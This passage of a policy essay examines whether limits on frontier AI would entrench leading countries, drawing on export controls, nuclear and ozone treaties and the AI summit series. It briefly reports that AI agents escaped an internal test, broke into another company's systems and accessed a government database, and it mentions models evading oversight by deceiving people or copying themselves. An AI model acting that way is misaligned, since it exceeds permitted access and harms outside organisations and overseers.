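| Ceiling of 150 for everyone | 150 | 108 | 1.4 |
| Leader's growth rate halved, follower's unchanged | 305 | 108 | 2.8 |
| Both growth rates halved | 305 | 50 | 6.1 |
| Only the present leader may pass 50 | 759 | 50 | 15.2 |
| Anyone may pass 50 with a licence that the follower cannot afford | 759 | 50 | 15.2 |
| The same licence, plus a ceiling of 150 for everyone | 150 | 50 | 3.0 |

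The leader starts at a capability level of 100 and the follower at 20. Without any limit, the leader grows 50% a year and reaches about 759 after five years, while the follower grows 40% a year and reaches about 108. The leader goes from five times the follower's capability to about seven times. The follower falls further behind even though it grows quickly, so the absence of limits does not protect against entrenchment.

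A ceiling of 150 for everyone stops the leader after one year. The follower keeps growing, and by the fifth year the leader's advantage has shrunk to 1.4 times. In the sixth year the follower also reaches the ceiling and the gap disappears, contrary to the entrenchment argument.

If only the present leader may pass 50, the follower has to stop there in its third year, when it would otherwise have reached about 55. The leader goes on to reach 759, more than fifteen times the follower's capability. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has roughly this form, since it recognises the weapons of five states and forbids everyone else to acquire them.

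The licence produces exactly the same numbers as the open privilege, although its wording treats everyone alike. A negotiator checking the draft for discrimination would therefore have to ask what the licence costs, who issues it and whether a public body could do the testing for developers that cannot pay.

Adding the ceiling to the licence lowers the multiple to 3, which is less than at the start, so the rule's defenders could fairly say that it had narrowed the gap. But the follower is stuck at 50 instead of reaching 108, and the gap will never close as long as the follower cannot get a licence.

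The effect of pacing also depends on whom it slows. If it slows only the leader, as the phrase "pacing the frontier" suggests, the multiple falls to 2.8. If it halves everyone's growth, the multiple still rises to 6.1, and the follower has less than half of what it would have had without the rule. Dar's warning is a good objection to the second arrangement, and an even better one to a privilege for present leaders.

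The example treats the two countries as independent, but followers learn from leaders' published methods and models, so stopping the leader might slow the follower down as well. It also assumes that a country at the ceiling stays there. The leader would keep its chips, engineers and data, and could pull ahead again within months if the treaty collapsed. Finke's imagined treaty has a short notice period for withdrawal to allow such a return to the race.

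Existing models present another difficulty, because some treaty proposals would set the threshold well below the level of today's frontier models. If the ceiling in the example were 50 and the leader could keep using what it had already built, the leader would stay at 100 and the follower would stop at 50, so a rule that appears equal would lock in a two-to-one lead.

The table leaves out the main issue for many poor countries, which have no developer at all and so stay at zero under every rule. They will buy or borrow AI from abroad. Without a limit, they might be able to rent a system at 759, while under the equal ceiling nobody could offer them more than 150. A government that follows the World Bank's advice to adopt existing tools could therefore dislike even a perfectly fair ceiling. It would object that the ceiling delays useful medicines and cheaper services, rather than that it entrenches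 the leader. This objection assumes that the leader will sell its best systems at an affordable price and that a system at 759 is safe to have in the world.

Not all limits on frontier AI would keep latecomers behind, though some would do so very effectively. A ceiling that applies equally to leaders, with affordable testing and no exemption for old models, would tend to help a capable follower such as India catch up. A licensing system run by the leading companies' home governments could shut India out even if its rules never mentioned India.

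### The complaint that catastrophe is a Northern agenda

Some critics argue that talk of runaway AI, mostly from rich countries, draws effort away from people whom AI already harms through surveillance, bias and bad working conditions. A fair ceiling would not satisfy these critics, who may have no wish to build frontier models.

In 2023, the academics Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, they argued that the harms of AI are real and present and come from the actions of the people and companies deploying it. They named the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices.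 In their view, warnings about imaginary "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the companies' choices.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, applied the argument to Africa in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She argued that AI imported from the West often fits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. On this view, dependence is one of the present harms, and a safety regime would not remove it if the same companies remained in charge of a more carefully tested product.

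The best-known example of the labour problem comes from Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to make ChatGPT safer. Anyone who judges safety only by the finished model would count the filter as a success and overlook the workers who labelled the data for it.

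Some civil-society groups brought a milder version of the complaint to the UN in 2026. They wanted its work on AI safety to extend beyond nuclear and biological dangers and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, with particular attention to data workers. They feared that a narrow definition of safety would become the default, but they did not ask the UN to ignore severe risks.

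Distrust of those who warn about AI adds to the complaint. Bengio acknowledged to the Security Council that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. He answered that independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour. The Council's choice of experts probably did not help him, because he works in Canada and the other outside speakers were the heads of three American companies. One of them, Delangue, warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery.

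Governments that speak of present harms do not always mean the same ones as activists do. Malaysia's foreign minister objected to data centres that use his region's water, energy and land while the profits go elsewhere. Jaishankar mentioned bias. The quotations that Jahangir and Hendrix collected from a dozen or so governments contain nothing about state surveillance, although this is one of the main concerns of digital-rights groups. An interior ministry may find it convenient to call catastrophic risk a distraction while ignoring the harm the ministry itself causes.

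Researchers in both the South and the North counter that severe AI risks are a Southern concern too. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), by the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues, argues that harm from such systems can cross borders and that countries with few defences will find it hardest to cope. Bengio told the Council much the same about cross-border harm, describing a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

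Events in 2026 support the claim about borders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,600 actions over five days. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia had no part in designing that agent or its test. These incidents were far from catastrophic, and the victims had good technical staff, so they show only that a failure in one country's laboratory can reach another country's government.

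The claim about weak defences is largely an inference, but the Scientific Panel makes it too, and the poorest states' shortage of doctors and cyberattack response teams strongly supports it. Amodei told the Council that someone might use AI to develop biological weapons. An engineered epidemic would be terrible in Norway and probably worse in Malawi, where far fewer people could get a hospital bed.

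This answers the charge that catastrophe matters only to the North, but not the claim that discussing catastrophe displaces other work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. Throughout, respondents were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

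The experiments measured public opinion in two rich countries, where people can worry about one more thing without neglecting another. An understaffed foreign ministry has to choose between subjects, so the complaint about crowding out may well be correct there. The UN as a whole has shown little sign of crowding out so far. The consultation for the Global Dialogue did not include limits on frontier models among the themes it offered, and the Security Council did not hold a meeting specifically on the safety of advanced systems until September 2026.

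Some measures would serve both camps. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. If the definition covers wrongful arrests caused by face recognition as well as agents that escape from a test, the system would be as useful to a digital-rights group in Nairobi as to a safety researcher in Montreal. A ceiling on training computation would help the digital-rights group much less, since most systems that misidentify people or rely on underpaid data workers would fall far below it.

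## Earlier technology controls and the distrust they left

Developing states have some experience of international limits on powerful technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons but barred other members from acquiring them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries extra time to comply and funded their compliance, and all of them joined. Diplomats' views of a draft limit on frontier AI will depend heavily on which of these treaties they have in mind.

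### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the only nuclear-weapon states under this definition, and no other country can become one.

Article II of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, and Article III requires these states to accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear work. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that inspections are obligatory only for these states, and that the treaty provides no means of verifying what the nuclear powers do to prevent proliferation.

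In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Members with the technology promise to help those without it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. According to *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI*, a summary on the website of the Buddhist leader Daisaku Ikeda, no other multilateral treaty binds the nuclear-weapon states to the goal of disarmament.

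Non-nuclear states' renunciation of nuclear weapons in Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has held up well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Developing states also gained from this, since few of them want a nuclear-armed neighbour. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from their region, before the NPT opened for signature.

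Delivery on Article IV has been less consistent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many poor countries use nuclear techniques to treat cancer and breed better crops. Enrichment is more contentious because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and suppliers have withheld them from governments they distrust. Iran Daily, a state newspaper, complains that non-nuclear states have met with suspicion when they pursued peaceful technology. Iran is not a neutral source, since it was secretly building an enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Still, the right to peaceful technology is weaker than the treaty's wording suggests, because it depends on suppliers' trust.

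The nuclear powers have fallen short most clearly on Article VI. The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through decisions and agreements in Washington and Moscow. But all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The other members had their best chance to press for more in 1995, when the NPT came up for renewal, but they extended it indefinitely and so could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

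### Why India called it apartheid

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in an American journal article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. He also argued that the nuclear regime legitimized the weapons of the Security Council's five permanent members while urging everyone else to disarm. India wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all.

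Singh also argued on security grounds that India sat between two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan. An essay in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected both arguments. It held that India was militarily safer than a decade earlier and that its "principled" arguments had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, took the grievance more seriously. In a book chapter on the Brookings website (2016), he traced the tests to disagreements that had festered for years.

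India's motives for its 1998 nuclear tests are open to dispute, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does divide its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The tests did not make this system more equal, since they gave India the weapons without taking them from anyone else, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks.

### Supplier groups

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its members agree on what to sell and on what conditions. In 1992 they extended their rules to dual-use goods, meaning ordinary industrial equipment that could also help make a bomb. Other groups of exporters coordinate controls on missile technology, on chemical and biological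 materials, and on conventional arms and advanced electronics.

Unlike treaties open to every state, these export control groups restrict membership, and their members decide by consensus. A country outside a group has no vote on a rule that may determine whether its laboratory can buy a machine tool. A government could keep every promise it made under the NPT and still have an exporter refuse its order. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and South Africa now belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the divide between members and outsiders isn't simply one between North and South.

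A dispute over computers in the 1980s resembles the present one over AI chips. The United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer its scientists wanted, partly because such machines can help design nuclear weapons, and offered a weaker model for weather forecasting. India set up a public research centre to build its own and unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The refusal delayed India, but the centre it prompted still builds supercomputers.

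In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, at American urging, from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. India had neither joined the NPT nor given up its weapons. States that had done both could reasonably conclude that a large enough country can benefit from defying the rules, which is a bad precedent for anyone who wants them to sign a limit on AI.

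### Different duties on climate

The 1992 UN climate convention treated inequality differently. Under its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", all countries must act, but those that caused more of the problem and have more money must do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this strictly, setting binding emission cuts for rich countries and none for developing ones.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and one of its main objections was that China and India had no targets. The 2015 Paris Agreement differentiates between countries more loosely, by letting every government set its own target. A rule that binds only the leading states can win developing states' consent and still fail because a leading state refuses it. That problem would be worse for AI, because a rule on frontier AI would be of little use without the United States and China.

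Climate finance has also left distrust. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that figure in 2022, and much of the money was loans. Governments that waited for it have good reason to ask that any money for AI arrive before restrictions take effect.

### The ozone treaty and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay the controls by ten years. China and India stayed out anyway. Both expected refrigerator sales to grow enormously, and neither wanted to pay to solve a problem that rich countries had created. If they had expanded production freely, they could have undone much of what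 the treaty achieved.

In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. They gave it $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. To switch from CFCs, a refrigerator manufacturer in India would need new equipment, retrained workers and perhaps a more expensive coolant. The Fund could pay for those things but not for a bigger factory. The government prepares a project with a UN agency or the World Bank, and a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides whether to finance it. If they can't all agree, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

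In 1999 the Executive Committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down their CFC production in stages. Rich countries had to end almost all use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had to do so by 2010. In over three decades the Fund has approved roughly $4 billion for projects of all kinds. By the World Bank's projection, five American companies will spend about that much on AI infrastructure every two days in 2026.

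The 1990 amendment acknowledges that developing states' ability to comply depends on finance and technology transfer, and it lets a country that cannot comply for lack of them bring its case to the other members. The treaty also puts pressure on countries to join, by banning trade in the controlled chemicals with those outside it. Even so, the Protocol is strong evidence against the idea that developing states resist binding limits as such. They accepted a limit that closed working factories once rich countries had agreed to go first and to pay.

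### Chips by country group

In AI, the United States has so far provided most of the evidence for the fear of exclusion. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the whole world into groups for the purchase of advanced AI chips:

| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, South Korea | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland | About 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies or under a security agreement |
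| Countries under American arms embargoes | China, Russia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Almost no access |

No African or Latin American country was in the top group, but Poland, Israel and Switzerland were also left out. Security ties mattered more than wealth. The cap would hardly have affected Malawi, because 50,000 such chips cost well over a billion dollars and small orders did not count towards the total. But it would have hurt countries with serious plans for data centres, such as India and Malaysia.

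In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Those countries had made a similar complaint. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as not being enforced.

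The older chip controls, which Washington introduced in October 2022 and widened a year later, stayed in place after the tiers ended. They are aimed mainly at China but also require licences for a number of other destinations, including Pakistan but not India or Nigeria. The administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again within months in return for a share of the revenue, and in December agreed to the sale of a more powerful one. A ministry planning a data centre for the 2030s would find it hard to rely on rules that change this fast.

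### The June 2026 cut-off

Restrictions on models followed restrictions on chips. Anthropic at first gave Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations. It then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, but the US government ordered it to stop less than two weeks later, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

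The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the more restricted version for the general public. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-American staff. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

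Officials were apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed this, saying the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

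On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", and a group of American organisations that protect critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos. That same day, at the government's request, OpenAI opened its new model to only a small group of partners. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), eighteen days after the episode began.

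The order nevertheless set a precedent by treating access to a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Unlike the chip tiers, the order treated Britain and Burkina Faso the same.

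India responded on 17 June, five days after the order, when Modi (2026) called for broad and inclusive access and said that "all democratic countries" should have such models. His wording would create its own tier of access, since many G77 members are not democracies.

The following week S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington at a summit on AI supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told reporters, as quoted in ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). His accounts of the American reply differ. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reports him as saying that access would not be cut off once the United States had provided it. The ANI report quotes him as saying that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". The second promise is much weaker, because Washington decides whom it trusts.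 Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary, also spoke of a gradual release to trusted partners, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

In India, the cut-off strengthened the case for domestic models. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reported that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled infrastructure. Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) described proposals from others for greater use of open models or a fund of $5 billion a year.

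The United States imposed and later withdrew both the chip tiers and the June order without an international agreement or a vote anywhere else. This is a good reason to distrust Washington as the administrator of a limit on AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose a treaty, which could include the protection against sudden cut-offs that Krishnan wanted.

### Who draws the comparisons

India has the best-known grievance about nuclear rules, but its leaders have mostly compared AI with nuclear technology to make other points. In October 2024 the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, likened the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons, according to Lokmat Times' *AI can be as dangerous for world as nuclear weapons* (2024). At the Delhi summit of February 2026, Modi used nuclear power as an example of how a technology can help or harm, according to Greater Kashmir (2026). By October 2026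 Jaishankar thought AI was hard to compare even with nuclear technology, because it has so many uses and will affect so many people. He called for regulation and guardrails as well as inclusiveness, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026), which summarises a television report.

Some commentators argue that AI will repeat the nuclear history of unequal access. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), an essay in a Pakistani newspaper, compares American offers of AI with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Ahmad argues that the plan let Washington decide who could have the knowledge and whom to cut off. He recalls the sanctions the United States imposed on Pakistan over its nuclear programme and concludes that expertise "was never really shared. It was leased". He does not speak for the Pakistani government,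 but its foreign minister has expressed a similar fear in warning about "technological exclusion".

The climate comparison has come from the UN Secretary-General, while the ozone treaty comes up mainly among researchers looking for a model that worked.

### Where the comparisons fail

Under the ozone treaty, a poor country could give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators because chemical companies could make substitutes. AI negotiations are harder because nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model with the same abilities. It is also harder to decide what a fund should pay for. The cost of converting a factory can be documented, but a country with no AI developer would lose services that do not exist yet. Current proposals for sharing AI's benefits have to put a price on that loss.

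Fewer countries contribute to the danger from frontier AI than to climate change. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, and a poor country's emissions grow as it develops, but a limit on frontier AI developers would at first require little from most developing states. The argument about historical responsibility is also weaker for AI, because the most serious risks come mostly from systems that nobody has built yet.

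The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because governments owned the weapons that the NPT covers and could make promises about them directly, whereas private companies build most leading AI models. This difference is smaller than it looks. The June order took effect within hours, so a government can evidently control a company on its own territory if it wants to.

The ease of copying AI models matters more. A country that lacks enriched uranium needs years and a large plant to produce it, but anyone can download an open model's weights in a day. An Indian firm that lost access to Fable in June could have turned to a Chinese open model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If that gap is small, a cut-off does little harm and no supplier group could enforce much. If it grows, they expect the United States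 to restrict access more aggressively, and the nuclear comparison would become more accurate.

AI also has no equivalent of the measurements nuclear inspectors rely on. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, and an inspector can take a sample to check the level. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the June order was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which is a request a bank's security team makes every day. An AI version of Article IV would have to guarantee access to a model's peaceful uses even though peaceful and dangerous uses may begin with identical instructions.

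## How the AI summits moved from safety to development

No AI agreement yet guarantees access to the technology as Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for peaceful nuclear energy. But access has become the main subject of the AI summits, which Britain started in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier models. South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024, France the third in February 2025, and India, the first host from the Global South, the fourth in February 2026. Developing states do not seem to have pushed safety off the agenda. Many of them signed strong language on danger at the first two summits, and most of that language was gone by the French summit, a year before India hosted.

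| Summit text | Countries signing | G77 members among them | Catastrophic or severe harm | Risk thresholds | Access and inclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 11 | Possible "catastrophic" harm | None | Support for capacity-building |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 10 | Weapons, escape from human control | Promise to identify them before Paris | A section on inclusivity |
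| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 16 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | First on the list of priorities |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 41 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Main subject |

The G77 figures leave out China. They follow the group's own membership, so they include wealthy Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but not Mexico.

*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. One of the six in the Paris declaration is the name of the Bletchley summit.

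### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain kept the first summit small, inviting about 100 people from 28 countries, including China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, these countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Chile, which weakens the claim that developing states regard catastrophic risk as a Northern preoccupation.

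Signing required little of these governments. They agreed to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, which gave Indian and Kenyan diplomats a benefit to report at home. Still, a government that strongly objected to talk of catastrophe could have refused to sign, and none of those present did.

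On the second day a smaller group of leaders met company executives to discuss safety testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singapore was the only G77 member. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which had helped to describe the danger, were not in this group.

The same division appeared in Seoul six months later. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and Singapore was again the only G77 member to sign. The next day a wider group of ministers signed a much more specific statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it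 could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

These examples are close to those the Global Call for AI Red Lines used sixteen months later. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, Mexico and the Philippines signed the Seoul agreement, along with most of the rich countries present. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

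The signatories at Seoul promised to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer could go past a threshold if its safeguards were good enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* overstated this promise when it reported that they would "set red lines", because a red line would forbid the system whatever its safeguards. The ministers also promised only to work on proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

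Sixteen companies made their own voluntary promises at Seoul. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, they agreed to adopt safety frameworks to keep the risks of their frontier systems tolerable. One of them was China's Zhipu AI, which took part although the Chinese government was absent.

### Paris

France invited far more countries. People from over 100 countries took part, and 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). This statement is different from the Paris Call on AI safety of November 2026. The new signatories included South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Cambodia and Uruguay, and Brazil returned as a signatory.

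The statement's first priority was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. Signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration, help developing countries build capacity, and go ahead with the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. On safety, they praised the first two summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity.

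A few months before the Paris summit, the thresholds had been an obvious next step for the series, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) listed them as one. The Paris statement does not mention them. Of the 27 countries that had promised at Seoul to work on the thresholds, 21 signed it, including Germany, Japan, Canada, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy European regulation. Britain complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little to address AI's dangers to national security. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but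 this fits the American position much better than it fits the reasons Britain gave.

### Who moved the agenda

The Paris summit is the best available test of whether the Global South caused the shift, because the agenda changed there even though a rich country was the host. France divided the work into five streams: public-interest AI, jobs, culture, global governance, and trust and safety. Safety had been the reason for the summit, but now it was only part of one stream. President Macron also used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. France has a leading AI developer, Mistral, and has reasons unrelated to developing states to compete for data centres.

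The test is not perfect, because India co-chaired the Paris summit and could well have encouraged the emphasis on access. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, also led the summit's governance working group with Verdier, a French diplomat. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, alongside companies, international organisations and civil society.

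But developing states were a smaller share of the signatories at Paris than at the earlier summits. G77 members made up 39 percent of the countries that signed at Bletchley and 28 percent at Paris. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted four more signatories at Paris, for a total of 64, but even if all four were developing states, the share would still have been below a third. If developing states' share of the signatories had caused safety to be dropped, it should have disappeared from the Bletchley and Seoul texts first.

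The size of the meeting probably mattered more than who attended. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a set of proposals written before Paris, suggested that a small group of the most advanced AI nations could make decisions more efficiently. Twenty-eight governments can discuss what a model would have to do to count as dangerous, but a host that wants signatures from more than a hundred, many of them without a testing institute, will prefer general principles.

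Rich governments kept moving in the same direction after Paris. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their work has changed less than their names suggest. But the new names show that the word "safety" had become unfashionable in both governments well before the New Delhi summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes that summit as a continuation of the French one, with a clear move towards innovation and national AI champions.

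Seven G77 members signed all four texts: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Over 27 months they signed a warning about catastrophe, then a promise on thresholds, then two texts with neither. They were probably willing to sign any reasonable text that didn't bind them, though all seven may have changed their minds. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they wanted limits at Bletchley or opposed them at New Delhi.

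### New Delhi's seven pillars

India opened its summit to the public, whereas the earlier ones were by invitation. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, though Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

Seven working groups, which India called chakras, prepared the declaration. Each pillar came with at least one voluntary initiative:

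| Pillar | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, tests and good practice |
| Science | Network of scientific institutions that use AI |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption |
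| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

The signatories made few promises about any of these initiatives. They mostly "take note" of them or "recognize" them. Access to AI resources was supposed to be the summit's main theme, but Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter itself.

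The Global AI Impact Commons is more concrete. Each entry sets out what a project achieved, the money and staff it used, and what another country would need to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that users in Africa are now trying out. The tool needs few resources, and a shared common-law tradition makes it easier to transfer. Singh and colleagues want the collection to include failures too, and warn that it will go out of date without permanent staff and funding.

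The full declaration, published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "human rights". It still addresses the subject to some extent in a section on secure and trusted AI, which supports security, industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". It does not mention governments' earlier worry about models escaping human control.

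The omissions on development are more surprising. At Bletchley, governments explicitly supported capacity-building in developing countries, but the New Delhi declaration mentions neither capacity-building nor developing countries by name. It also drops the Paris statement's warning about market concentration and omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that reportedly troubled the US government in Paris. If the Global South had simply replaced the North's priorities with its own, the declaration should have contained firmer demands on development.

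American preferences seem to better explain at least some of the declaration's thinness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, yet it endorsed the declaration. Brookings infers that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. India got the American signature that France had failed to get, and Britain, China and Russia also signed. So did Norway and Finland, which seven months later led the call for control of frontier models.

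Nearly all of the declaration's wording was settled before the delegates arrived in New Delhi. A revised draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. The governments may have bargained hard over earlier drafts.

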